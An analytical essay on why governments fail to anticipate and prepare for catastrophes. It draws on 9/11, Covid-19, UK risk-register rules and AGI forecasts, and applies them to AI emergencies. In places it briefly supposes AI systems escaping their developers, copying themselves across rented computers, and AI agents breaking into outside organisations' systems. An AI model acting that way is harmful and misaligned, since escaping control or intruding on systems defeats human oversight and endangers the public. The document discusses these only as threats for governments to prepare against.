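Some of the record before the September 11 attacks does show a failure of imagination. In 1996 President Clinton set up a commission on aviation security under Vice President Al Gore. It consulted experts inside and outside government at length, but its report did not mention suicide hijackings or the use of aircraft as weapons. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center never analysed how terrorists might use a plane as a weapon, although suicide attacks had become a main tactic of Middle Eastern terrorists. The attacks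 killed nearly 3,000 people, but a week earlier even Richard Clarke, the White House adviser who pressed hardest for action, had asked his superiors to imagine hundreds of American deaths.

Other officials considered the possibility of a suicide hijacking and dismissed it. In August 1999 intelligence staff at the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American civil aviation, listed a suicide hijacking among their main scenarios. They judged it unlikely because it would give al-Qaeda no chance to negotiate the release of prisoners. That reasoning assumed that al-Qaeda wanted what earlier hijackers had wanted. Planners at the command responsible for North American air defence considered an exercise scenario in which a hijacked airliner from overseas crashed into the Pentagon, but dropped it as unrealistic and a distraction from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea.

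Officials also ignored warnings. In the summer of 2001 the director of central intelligence and his counterterrorism staff did all they could to warn of a large attack, but FBI headquarters did not press its field offices to respond. In late August the CIA's leaders received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", about a man arrested after behaving suspiciously at a Minnesota flight school. The briefing did not change the warnings the government issued.

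The rest of the evidence concerns preparations that nobody made. In 1998 Clarke ran a paper exercise in which terrorists seized a Learjet in Atlanta, filled it with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but would need the president to tell them when they could fire, and there was no mechanism for asking him. The exercise ended without a clear solution. That December the director of central intelligence wrote "We are at war" in a memorandum saying he wanted no people or resources spared. The head of the National Security Agency thought it applied only to the CIA, while CIA officials thought it was meant for everyone else. The Counterterrorist Center finally got about ten more analysts for strategic work on al-Qaeda, which officials regarded as a major bureaucratic victory, but the new unit's chief did not start work until 10 September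 2001.

A failure of imagination therefore explains only part of what went wrong. At least one agency had named the threat, others had considered versions of it, and a Justice Department lawyer had studied the legal issues of shooting down an airliner, apparently on his own initiative. But no office had the job of turning such ideas into questions for intelligence officers and changes to cockpit doors.

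The 9/11 Commission proposed to fill this gap by "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination". It drew on methods that American intelligence had developed after Pearl Harbor, mainly to watch the Soviet Union. Under these methods, analysts think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack, identify telltale signs of the most dangerous possibilities, collect intelligence on those signs where they can, and adopt defences that would stop the attack or at least give earlier warning.

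Analysts who applied the first step to aircraft would soon have seen that al-Qaeda lacked suicide attackers who could fly large jets. Flight training would then have been a sign to watch for, and people who heard about the arrest in Minnesota would have seen why it mattered. The Commission found no evidence that anyone had regularly applied these methods to al-Qaeda, except in work on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. That makes the proposal plausible, but it also means that the attacks did not test it.

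### Imagining distant futures

In *Cognitive representations of the future*, Tonn, Hemrick and Conrad (2006) surveyed 572 people from 24 countries online. When respondents heard the word "future", they thought of a point 15 years ahead on average (median 10 years). Their ability to imagine the future went "dark" at around 15 to 20 years. About 45 per cent believed that humanity would become extinct, so many of them probably expected a catastrophe they could not picture.

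These are self-reports, and people who answer a web survey about the future may think about it more than most. Tonn and Conrad (2007) followed up with another survey, of a convenience sample. They suggested that training people to imagine possible futures might give them the confidence to think about the future more, but a survey can't show that such training works.

According to construal-level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, people think more abstractly about events that seem more distant in time, place or likelihood, which may explain the fading. In Trope and Liberman's experiments, people tended to describe how they would do an activity when it was in the near future and why they would do it when it was in the distant future. Similarly, an official asked about an AI emergency in 2045 might talk about protecting the public, but if asked about one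 next Tuesday might want to know whom to call. If so, planners who want usable answers should set a scenario in today's ministry, with its current staff, even if they think the event is years away.

People also tend to judge an event more likely when it is easier to imagine. In an experiment published in 1985, Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues told students about a disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others about vague ones, such as an inflamed liver. Students who tried to imagine having the familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease than students who had only read about them. Trying to imagine the vague symptoms had the opposite effect. This supports Schelling's suspicion that people confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. It also suggests that asking officials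 to imagine a vague "AI takeover" could make them less worried, regardless of the actual danger, and that a vivid story could make them too worried.

These findings apply only loosely to institutions. A forestry service can plant trees to fell in eighty years because its rules require it, even if no forester can picture the felling. Institutions can also pay people to look further ahead. McKiernan (2016), in *Prospective thinking*, says that scenario exercises let people imagine further into the future than they normally would, although researchers know little about the mental processes involved. But an institution can also fail to consider an event that several of its members have imagined, as the American government did before the attacks of September 2001. That failure was caused by how the agencies divided their work, which experiments on students cannot reveal.

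The limit on how far ahead people can imagine also has limited relevance to AI. Many of the AI emergencies that worry researchers could happen within a few years, well inside the range that Tonn's respondents said they could imagine. Unfamiliarity is probably the larger obstacle, because no official has lived through such an emergency.

### Unwelcome foresight

Christoph Meyer, a professor at King's College London who studies warnings about conflict, thinks failures of imagination get too much of the blame. In a column for Centrum Balticum, a think-tank on the Baltic region, he argues that the quality of analysis matters, but leaders' willingness to use it matters more. Useful foresight tends to disrupt existing policies. It may reveal a weakness in defence or energy supply that leaders feel they lack the money or political support to fix, so they and their officials find ways to keep it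 hidden. He cites a 1990 American intelligence estimate on the break-up of Yugoslavia and a 2020 German assessment that a new Taliban emirate was Afghanistan's most likely longer-term future.

Stalin is an extreme example. According to the publisher's description of *Surprise Attack* (Betts, 1982), he had abundant warning of Germany's plans to invade in 1941 but believed he could prevent an attack by avoiding defensive measures that might provoke one. Accepting the warnings would have meant abandoning that policy.

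Meyer's research gives more mixed results than his column. *The underlying causes of strategic surprise in EU foreign policy* (Ikani and Meyer, 2022) draws on interviews with 55 officials about two events that surprised the European Union, the Arab uprisings of 2010–11 and Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. The EU's intelligence analysis centre had written a paper that anticipated key aspects of the uprisings well in advance, but it had little measurable effect. Few people received it, and its title included the phrase "worst case scenarios", which implied that they were unlikely. The centre's reports were generally classified even when they drew only on public sources, and EU missions in the region had no secure way to read them. Most of these problems were administrative and could just as easily have kept officials from reading a welcome report.

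The same study found that the EU's difficulty in these cases lay in "generating and testing worst-case hypotheses", not in a shortage of information. The United States and Britain collected far more intelligence but foresaw no more than the EU did. The difficulty is close to Schelling's poverty of expectations. In late 2013, EU analysts thought it likely that Ukraine's president would abandon an agreement with the EU, and that serious protests would follow if he did. They were right on both counts, but the most surprising event was the covert Russian operation that came afterwards.

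King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019) also describes Meyer as puzzled by the frequent claim that leaders had received excellent warnings and ignored them. The resulting book, *Warning about War* (2019), which he wrote with Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto, covers Rwanda, Darfur, Georgia and Ukraine. It challenges accounts that mainly blame leaders for being unreceptive and lacking political will, and argues that a warning's success also depends on the type of conflict, the political setting and the relationship between the person who gives the warning and the person who receives it. Researchers who emphasise how leaders receive warnings still recommend a version of the Commission's routine. One lesson Ikani (2022) draws from a related book on European surprises is that governments should systematically ask "what if" questions and work out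 what signs they would expect to see.

The weeks before the year 2000 offer some evidence that leaders can act on a warning they accept. The American government mobilised against terrorism in a way it did not repeat in the summer of 2001. The public was already nervous about computer failures at the new year, Jordan had arrested al-Qaeda terrorists, and a customs agent had caught a man bringing explosives from Canada. The 9/11 Commission attributes much of the response to shared information, since the arrests were on the television news and not only in secret briefings. Officials needed no extra imagination to respond to plots that the police had already uncovered, but a government that waits for this kind of proof may get it only from the disaster itself.

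### Disasters that never happen

Most imaginable disasters never happen, but investigators study only those that do. Suppose a security agency's files describe 1,000 possible attacks, each with an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of happening in the next decade. The chance that at least one will happen is about 63 per cent. If one does, investigators will find the memo that described it and ask why nobody acted. But an official reading the files beforehand would have seen 1,000 equally plausible memos, of which on average 999 would describe attacks that did not happen.

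Clarke made a similar point to the Commission. He said a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands, of warnings about terrorist threats. He also admitted that his policy advice would not have prevented the attacks even if the new administration had adopted it immediately. In a later paper that SKMurphy quotes, Wohlstetter compared people who look back on a disaster to someone who reads the last page of a detective story first and then finds the clues easy to spot. She thought most histories of Pearl Harbor presented the clues without the confusion that had surrounded them.

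This is a good reason not to treat an old memorandum as proof of negligence, but a weaker reason not to use imagination at all, because a government doesn't need a separate plan for every memorandum. *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks* (Boyd and Wilson, 2021) suggests analysing harmful conditions, such as a loss of electricity, whatever events lead to them. A hundred of the imagined attacks might all cut off power to hospitals, and generators would help in every case. Planners can also look for signs that cost little to monitor. Asking flight schools to report suspicious students would have been far cheaper than keeping fighters on alert over every American city, although somebody would have had to check the false alarms.

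A fairer test of an institution is whether it had a reasonable way of choosing which possibilities to examine and whether it followed up on them. The Federal Aviation Administration might have had a reasonable way of choosing but failed to follow up.

### Which failure fits AI

Many people have now imagined an AI catastrophe. Forecasters have argued about its probability for months at a time, researchers answer surveys about it, and the British government has published scenarios for AI in 2030. Failure of imagination was a fairer criticism in 2021, when Boyd and Wilson noted that Britain's public risk register mentioned AI once, in passing. Officials now face the problem Clarke described, in which any particular warning is one of a great many.

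Planners who foresee a threat can still fail to imagine how to respond to it. New Zealand had a pandemic plan before Covid-19, but like Britain's, it focused on influenza. Boyd and Wilson point out that the country's leaders had not considered closing the border and managing quarantine, the measures that eventually worked best. Likewise, a government could accept that an AI system might escape its developer without ever asking who could order the copies shut down. Clarke's Learjet exercise revealed the same kind of gap.

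Whether the failure is one of imagination also depends on the kind of catastrophe. Officials already know about cyberattacks and pandemics, but governments have done little about many of the resilience measures that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend. In these cases, governments have failed to pay for preparations whose value is not in serious dispute.

Loss of control is a less clear example of a failure of imagination, because informed people disagree about how likely it is. A government that considered the evidence and sided with the sceptics would have made a judgement that might turn out to be correct. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 make it harder to dismiss loss of control merely because it sounds strange.

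Concentration of power comes closest to Meyer's unwelcome foresight. Government planners have little incentive to describe how people in their own government might seize power. Boyd and Wilson observe that most government bodies do not monitor the government itself as a source of long-term risk. Parliaments, courts and auditors are better placed to commission such a scenario.

The failure to pay for preparation fits best, mainly because it explains why governments neglect measures that both sides of the AI debate support. This conclusion is tentative, since a government that privately considers the risk negligible can look the same from outside as one that takes it seriously but won't spend money. Both may publish a worried speech and leave the emergency team without staff. A legislature could tell them apart by asking ministers for their written estimate of the risk, with reasons, and the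 costed preparations they turned down.

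## Time horizons and what they exclude from preparation

Ministers who accept that a danger is real may still not pay to prepare for it, because the benefit would come after the period they plan for. Four time horizons affect how a government prepares for an AI catastrophe. The electoral horizon is the time until voters next judge the government, which in Britain is about five years at most. The budgetary horizon is how far ahead the finance ministry commits money. The risk-assessment horizon is the period over which officials consider whether an event could happen. The threat horizon is the time until the event becomes possible, which depends mainly on the technology.

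Suppose AI systems become able to copy themselves across rented computers in January 2032, and a government needs four years to build the means to stop them. If its officials look five years ahead, they will first consider the risk in January 2027 and can be ready in 2031. If they look only two years ahead, they will not consider it until January 2030 and will be ready in 2034, two years late. This example is optimistic because it assumes that officials can foresee the date and that ministers act at once.

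### Elections and budgets

The best-known evidence that elections discourage preparation comes from American natural disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared presidential election results in each county with records of disasters and federal spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster, but not on preparedness beforehand. The paper estimated that $1 spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. Moving money from relief to preparedness would therefore save the country a great deal but probably lose the president's party votes.

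The $15 figure is an average for floods, storms and similar events, which happen often enough for researchers to measure the damage avoided, so it can't be applied to AI. The finding about voters probably does apply, because voters know who sent a relief payment but rarely notice a disaster that didn't reach them. An AI emergency team that shut down a dangerous system in its first hour would have little to show the public.

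Governments sometimes impose costs now for benefits decades later. Alan Jacobs's *Governing for the Long Term* (2011) compares pension reforms in Britain, Germany, Canada and the United States to find out when. He concludes that politicians invest when they feel safe enough from punishment by voters, expect large benefits for society, and have institutions that let them overcome organised groups that would rather pass the cost to someone else. Canada's reform of the late 1990s, for example, raised contributions to build up a fund for future pensioners.

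AI preparations could meet the first condition easily, since most of them cost far less than pensions. The second is harder to meet because nobody can show a minister when, or whether, an AI emergency will happen, whereas actuaries can show roughly when a pension fund will run out. *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), a later study by Jacobs and Scott Matthews, suggests that voters have a similar difficulty. In its survey experiments, people preferred benefits now more because they doubted that distant benefits would ever arrive than because they were impatient. If that is right, ministers might win more support for AI preparations that also help with ordinary cyberattacks and power cuts, because voters can see those benefits sooner.

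Budgets usually run for less time than a parliament. The British Treasury's 2025 spending review set departments' day-to-day budgets to spring 2029 and their investment budgets to spring 2030. But governments can make exceptions. The Resilience Action Plan (UK Government, 2025) announced a ten-year programme of flood and coastal defences starting in April 2026, with £4.2bn for the first three years. Maps show which of England's 6.3 million at-risk properties flood defences would protect, but no such map exists for AI.

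### Discounting and cutting off

Discounting is economists' standard way to give the future less weight without ignoring it. It reduces the value of a cost or benefit by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At a rate of r a year, a loss t years away keeps 1/(1 + r)^t of its value. The Treasury has long used 3.5 per cent a year for most public projects. At that rate, a loss of £100bn counts as £81bn if it is six years away, £36bn if thirty years away, and about £3bn if a century away.

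People disagree about the right discount rate, particularly when the losses include the lives of future generations. But even a high rate reduces the weight of later losses gradually, while an assessment that looks only five years ahead gives full weight to a loss in year five and none to the same loss in year six. Discounting alone would reduce the £100bn loss to £1bn by year six only if the Treasury used a rate of about 115 per cent a year.

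Cut-offs are reasonable for preparations that take less time than the horizon. Officials who write emergency plans want to know what might happen soon, and they revise their assessments regularly. A risk beyond the horizon today will come within it later, so excluding it now postpones the work without implying that the loss is unimportant. But if a preparation takes longer than the horizon, waiting until the risk enters the assessment leaves too little time to finish.

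### Checking the British rules

Britain's government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. The latest edition, the *National Risk Register 2026* (UK Government, 2026), came out on 14 July 2026 and covers 87 risks and eight linked scenarios. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) explains how officials assess them. The department responsible for a risk describes its "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after setting aside highly unlikely extremes. It then estimates how likely that scenario is and how much harm it would do in seven areas, such as human welfare and essential services. After outside experts have challenged the results, officials plot each risk on a grid of likelihood and impact, each scored from 1 to 5.

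The grid helps determine who writes a plan. According to internal guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), risks in the red area of an earlier version were likely to need specific plans, while departments could handle other risks through general plans for common consequences, such as a loss of power.

Critics say this system fails to account for AI catastrophe. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) states that the assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. The paper also says the assessment treats AI as a chronic risk, meaning a slow, continuing problem, rather than an acute one that needs an emergency response. Some of these three claims are better supported than others.

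The two-year limit on the UK government's risk assessment is largely out of date. An early government leaflet, *Fact Sheet 2*, described an assessment that looked 20 years ahead. Sam Hilton of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk told a House of Lords committee that officials were looking five years ahead by 2019 and cut the period to two that year (*Written evidence (RSK0092)*). In a 2023 Lords debate, a member of that committee complained that officials had rarely thought more than two years ahead, "let alone a parliamentary term" (*Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*). But the assessment completed in 2022 had already returned to five years for accidents and natural hazards, while keeping two years for malicious acts such as terrorism and cyberattacks (Cabinet Office, *Risk assessment methodology*). The 2026 guide has the same periods and explains that the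 one for malicious acts is shorter because those threats change more quickly.

This division produces odd results for AI. The five-year period would presumably apply to a developer accidentally losing control of a self-copying system, but officials would look only two years ahead for a hostile state deliberately releasing the same software. The government would need many of the same powers to stop it in either case.

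The 1-in-100,000 floor is harder to check. The guidance that the Inquiry published required evidence that a risk had at least that probability in the next year. (Elsewhere the guidance gives the equivalent percentage as 0.00001, which is a hundred times too small.) Officials could, however, include an attack of any probability if they had credible evidence that someone had the intent and capability to carry it out and that Britain was vulnerable. In the 2026 guide, the lowest likelihood band covers everything under 0.2 per cent, with no stated minimum. Officials may still apply a floor in the classified assessment.

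The older assessment could have included an AI-assisted biological attack under the exception if the intelligence services had known of a group planning one. Loss of control could not easily have qualified this way and would have had to qualify on probability, because it need not involve a human attacker whose intent anyone could assess, and experts disagree about whether an AI system can have intentions in the relevant sense.

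The third claim is correct, but the government has softened the rule. The 2026 guide lists "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as a chronic risk, alongside climate change and resistance to antibiotics. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), a separate document, covers 26 such risks. Departments must now also show how each chronic risk, including AI, makes sudden emergencies worse. The guide's example is AI making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

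The classification affects how the government prepares. According to the Resilience Action Plan, a department plans for each risk in the National Security Risk Assessment, whereas the government generally deals with chronic risks through changes in policy and strategy. That approach suits the slow loss of jobs or human influence, but not a system that escapes over a weekend. The guide's list of the most significant risks includes pandemics, cyberattacks and digital failures, but no AI system acting outside human control. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that Britain's only current route to preparing for an AI emergency is a separate review of the government's response capabilities. This may be too strong now that departments have to consider AI within acute risks, but they start from the emergencies already on the list.

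### Quieter filters

The published guidance contains other rules that could exclude an AI catastrophe even if it met the time and probability criteria. One let officials set a risk aside because they had too little evidence to assess it. This sensibly keeps speculation out of a document meant to guide spending, but under deep uncertainty it also removes the risks the government knows least about. Hilton makes the related complaint that the probability floor forced assessors to exclude risks on the basis of "extremely speculative estimates of likelihood".

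Departments also tended to judge likelihood from the recent past. Hilton reports that officials added volcanic ash to the assessment only in 2012, after eruptions in Iceland in 2010 and 2011, although records from the 1700s suggested that such an event was very likely. A speaker in the same House of Lords debate said the government had changed the likelihood of a massive solar storm from one in 100 years to one in 200 because more than a century had passed without one. Even if the true rate were one in 100 years, a century would have a 37 per cent chance of passing without a storm, so the lack of one is weak evidence of a lower rate. A government that rates AI risks this way will treat every year without a disaster as evidence that the risk is lower.

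Another rule avoided duplicates by favouring one generic scenario when two risks had similar consequences. Like Boyd and Wilson's advice to plan for harmful conditions whatever causes them, the rule saves effort but works less well when the cause affects the response. After an ordinary cyberattack, engineers can restore a bank's systems from backups. If an AI system on servers abroad keeps attacking, someone also has to get those servers switched off.

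The impact scale Hilton describes had a top score of 5, which began at about 1,000 deaths or £10bn of economic damage. He calculates that Covid-19 would have scored 7 or 8 if the scale had continued in the same pattern. An AI-assisted attack that killed 2,000 people and one that killed 2 million would both have scored 5, so a minister looking only at the grid could not have told them apart.

A reasonable worst case also leaves out the highly unlikely versions of each risk. For a heavy-tailed risk, such as a pandemic, those versions can account for most of the total harm. Hilton adds that departments may choose a worst case partly based on what they could realistically plan for. He cites the influenza scenario, which officials chose because it was "reasonable for the NHS to plan for". If so, the scenario's place on the grid depended on the limits of the health service as well as the danger.

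### AI estimates against the floor

The 2022 tournament's median forecasts for human extinction from AI by 2100 were 3 per cent among experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. Converting these to yearly chances tests the 1-in-100,000 floor. If the yearly chance q stays constant over the 78 years, a total probability P gives q = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/78).

For the experts, q is about 0.039 per cent a year, or 1 in 2,600, which is 39 times the floor. For the superforecasters, it is about 0.0049 per cent, or 1 in 20,000, which is about five times the floor. So even the more sceptical group's estimate would have been high enough, on average, for the government to include human extinction in its assessment.

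The average does not show how the risk changes over time, however. The participants may have thought that most of the danger lay late in the century, once AI was far more capable. If the superforecasters put the chance for the coming year at less than a fifth of their long-run average, it would have fallen below the floor. On the other hand, extinction is the most extreme outcome anyone asked about. An AI disaster that killed a few thousand people in Britain would reach the top of the impact scale, and it must be more likely than extinction, since almost any path to extinction would first kill that many people there.

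On the current five-year scale, the constant rates give about 0.2 per cent for the experts, right at the edge of the lowest band, and 0.02 per cent for the superforecasters, well inside it. A risk in a low band can still appear on the register. The 2026 guide gives a page of advice on a national power outage, which it calls a low-likelihood risk with catastrophic impact. If officials leave out loss of control, its classification as chronic and the difficulty of assessing it are stronger reasons than its probability.

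### One worst case for pandemics

Covid-19 showed that a government can have the wrong plan for a risk even when neither the time limit nor the floor excludes it. A pandemic was among the highest-ranked risks throughout David Cameron's time as prime minister, but he agreed in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 1 Public Hearing on 19 June 2023* (2023) that this risk was specifically an influenza pandemic.

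Officials did list other new diseases separately, but with a far smaller worst case. In the House of Lords' *Pandemic has exposed UK is vulnerable to variety of extreme risks*, Lord Arbuthnot, the chair of its risk committee, says the government had been advised to expect up to 100 deaths from a coronavirus pandemic. By the time he spoke, COVID-19 had killed more than 140,000 people in the UK.

The influenza scenario then shaped the preparations. Hilton found that the health department's strategy included few measures for slowing the spread of a disease beyond possible school closures and isolating people who were ill, and did not cover lockdowns. He argues that the narrow focus also affected stockpiles and plans for developing vaccines. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the preparations did not account for people spreading the virus without symptoms, which made a plan based on isolating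 the ill much less useful.

Civil servants told Hilton and his co-author that the evidence available in 2017 had seemed to justify the focus on influenza. Hilton disagrees, because academic papers from that time warned that other pandemics could kill millions. That dispute is partly about hindsight, but the choice of a single scenario is easier to criticise, because planners didn't need to predict a coronavirus to ask how the plan would work against a disease that spread differently. They could have changed one assumption at a time, such as when people become infectious, to find where the plan stopped working.

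The Inquiry reached a similar conclusion in its Module 1 report of July 2024, on the country's resilience and preparedness. It recommended that the government assess a wider range of scenarios instead of relying on single worst-case ones. It said assessments should also cover long-term risks and how they interact with short-term ones, ways to prevent or reduce an emergency, the effects on vulnerable people, and the country's actual capacity to respond. One list of proposals submitted to the Inquiry went further, suggesting that officials check whether a risk is plausible but stop ranking risks by likelihood (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023).

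The government replied in January 2025 and has accepted much of the criticism. In an update that July, the UK Government (2025) described new panels of outside experts, the use of "red teams" to challenge its assumptions, and a trial with the Royal Academy of Engineering of an assessment based on what the country could cope with. It also promised to examine how additional scenarios "can be referenced more prominently", which is a weaker commitment than replacing the single worst case.

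A year later, the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) reported that the review was considering multiple scenarios for each risk, and that officials would start applying its lessons in 2027. The government has already broadened its pandemic planning to cover five routes of transmission. The 2026 register still has one pandemic scenario for an unknown disease, in which up to half the population falls ill. But the UK Health Security Agency has published a separate assessment of health risks, with scenarios that include a novel coronavirus and diseases that spread through food, insects or sexual contact.

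The same mistake would be easy to make with AI. A department told to write one reasonable worst case might choose a large cyberattack, because it has experience of smaller ones. Even a good plan for a cyberattack could be of little use if a company lost control of a model, or if someone used AI to make a pathogen.

### Lead time

Lead time is the time between deciding to build a capability and being able to use it. For a power to shut down data centres, it might include a year to draft a law, a year to pass it, a year to recruit engineers and agree procedures with companies, and a year to rehearse. On that schedule, a government that begins in January 2027 would be ready in January 2031. Planners then need to estimate what share of the probability of an emergency falls before that date.

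The four-year figure is invented but plausible. The government's pandemic strategy, published in March 2026, sets out improvements that will continue until 2030. Even changing how officials assess risks, which requires no new buildings or equipment, will have taken at least two and a half years from the Inquiry's recommendation to first use in 2027.

A preparation will be ready in time only if the warning leaves enough time for ministers to decide and for the work to be done. If a capability takes four years to build, a five-year horizon leaves ministers one year to decide. With a two-year horizon, they would have to decide two years before the risk entered the assessment. The shorter period for malicious acts is therefore a problem, even though those threats do change quickly. Officials may be right that they can't say much about attackers in 2031, but they have to decide now whether to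 start building defences that would be ready by then.

Lead time also affects the order of work. An agreed list of contacts at each AI company might take a few weeks to prepare, and a temporary legal arrangement a few months. Both would be useful under almost any forecast. A minister who expects an AI emergency very soon has less reason to fund a four-year programme, other things being equal. But the programme could still help with later emergencies, and parts of it may work before the whole is complete.

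### How soon

Forecasts for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all cognitive work, differ by decades. AGI is an imperfect proxy for danger. AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems in 2026, which was dangerous whether or not they counted as AGI, and AGI might arrive without any catastrophe. AGI forecasts are still useful because many of the worst scenarios assume systems at about that level, and no comparable set of forecasts exists for the emergencies themselves.

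The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Under the survey's demanding definition, AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

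Multiplying the experts' 80 per cent by one half gives about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. If that probability is spread evenly over the years from mid-2026, the chance of AGI before January 2031 is roughly 8 per cent. A capability that takes four years to build, begun in January 2027, would therefore very probably be ready before AGI. Each year of delay would add a little under 2 percentage points to the chance that AGI arrives first. The even spread is only an assumption. The institute has also said, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), that recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

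At the other end, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance that an AI will build its own successor without human involvement at about 30 per cent by 2027 and 60 per cent by the end of 2028. The Decoder reported his figures in *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (May 2026). This is a different event from AGI, and Clark's company has a commercial interest in the subject. On his figures, the four-year capability would more likely than not come too late for that event, and so would one that took two years.

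Much of the argument for early dates relies on work by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's "time horizon", which is unrelated to how far ahead anyone plans. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports a rise from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The time horizon doubled every 89 days since 2024, and about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019.

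METR later corrected its method, cutting its estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The AI Futures Project, a group known for forecasting early and rapid change, estimated a longer doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026). In May METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

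A person works about 2,000 hours a year, which is seven doublings from 16 hours. If the doubling time is four months, AI would reach year-long tasks in July 2028, counting from March 2026, when METR tested the model. At METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, it would reach them around the end of 2029. The four-year capability would be ready first only if the doubling time exceeded about 8.3 months, which is longer than any of these estimates.

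The calculation extends the trend far beyond what METR can measure, so its dates are not forecasts. A model that fails at a task half the time is a serious problem if nobody checks its work. But an attacker may need to succeed only once, so the same model may be useful for cyberattacks even if it is too unreliable for office work. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and results that are easy to score, unlike much of the work people do in a year. Progress could slow if companies run short of money, electricity or useful data.

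These forecasts differ too widely for a government to plan around a single date. Its assessments could instead look at least as far ahead as its slowest preparations require. Hilton praises the Thames Estuary 2100 plan for a similar approach to flood defences, since planners can adapt it to faster or slower sea-level rise. But those planners can track the sea level with tide gauges, while METR's equivalent measure for AI has already reached the top of its scale.

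## Anticipation capacity and whether Western governments lag

An assessment that looks ten years ahead is little use if nobody in government understands the technology or can act on the findings. Anticipation capacity is an institution's ability to notice, imagine and prepare for a disruption before it happens. It has at least five parts, which outsiders can check separately.

To prepare for an AI that copies itself across rented computers, a government needs scanning, meaning that someone has the job of following AI developments and hears quickly from companies when something goes wrong. It also needs technical experts who can examine an odd program on a server and judge whether it is an escaped AI. Officials need to have worked through this scenario beforehand, and the results need a route to ministers and budgets, so that a named person has to accept or reject each proposed preparation.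 Someone also needs the legal power to order a hosting company to switch off a machine.

Strength in one part doesn't make up for a gap in another, so an index that averaged the parts would hide such gaps. A government with excellent scientists but no legal powers could describe the emergency accurately while the copies kept spreading. If it had sweeping powers but no scientists, it might switch off the wrong machines.

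Critics who say that Western governments lag may mean that these governments are failing to keep up with AI, are behind other governments, or are less capable than they used to be. A government could employ the world's best AI testers, and so be ahead of every other government, yet have no plan for what to do if a model escapes.

### The United States

The United States is the clearest example of a government with less capacity for anticipation than it used to have. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, closed the Strategic Futures Group. The group's main job was *Global Trends*, a public report on the decades ahead that American intelligence had published every four years since the late 1990s.

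Gabbard's office, known as ODNI, oversees the country's intelligence agencies. According to ODNI's *FACT SHEET* on the reorganisation, the group had neglected its purpose and officials had used it to push a partisan agenda. Her team reviewed a draft of the 2025 report and concluded that it broke professional standards of analysis to promote views that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities". Saving money seems to have mattered less, since ODNI estimated the savings from four other units it was cutting back or merging but gave no figure for this one.

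Critics suspected another motive. According to SAN's *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, former officials told the New York Times that the report's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that the report had ever pursued a political agenda and said the country might now be unprepared for threats such as climate change. SAN adds that a later president could struggle to restore the report, because it takes months to produce and traditionally appears soon after a new administration takes office.

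Outsiders can't judge the complaint about analytical standards without seeing the draft, and Sullivan was defending work done under his own administration. But contradicting a president's priorities doesn't make a forecast flawed, and Meyer would expect useful foresight to do so sometimes.

But *Global Trends* was never well suited to AI. One edition came out in March 2021 and the next was due in 2025, so ChatGPT and several generations of successors arrived in between. The same reorganisation made other cuts that bear more directly on AI catastrophe. ODNI scaled back its centres for biosecurity and cyber threats, arguing that the National Intelligence Council already monitored weapons proliferation and cyberattacks. If so, little may be lost. ODNI also told IARPA, its research agency, to work on near-term problems instead of "long-term concepts that may or may not be relevant". IARPA had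 earlier run the tournament in which Tetlock tested his forecasters.

On 4 October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the new Director of National Intelligence, in charge of preparing the government for AI by naming him to lead a Super Intelligence Force. The administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Trump said the force would consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure companies and AI developers, among others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

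The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and its members include the vice president and the defence secretary, according to the Hindustan Times. Clayton's three vice chairs run the Federal Trade Commission, the government's personnel office and the Pentagon's research and engineering. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October. Emil Michael, one of the vice chairs, will build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards).

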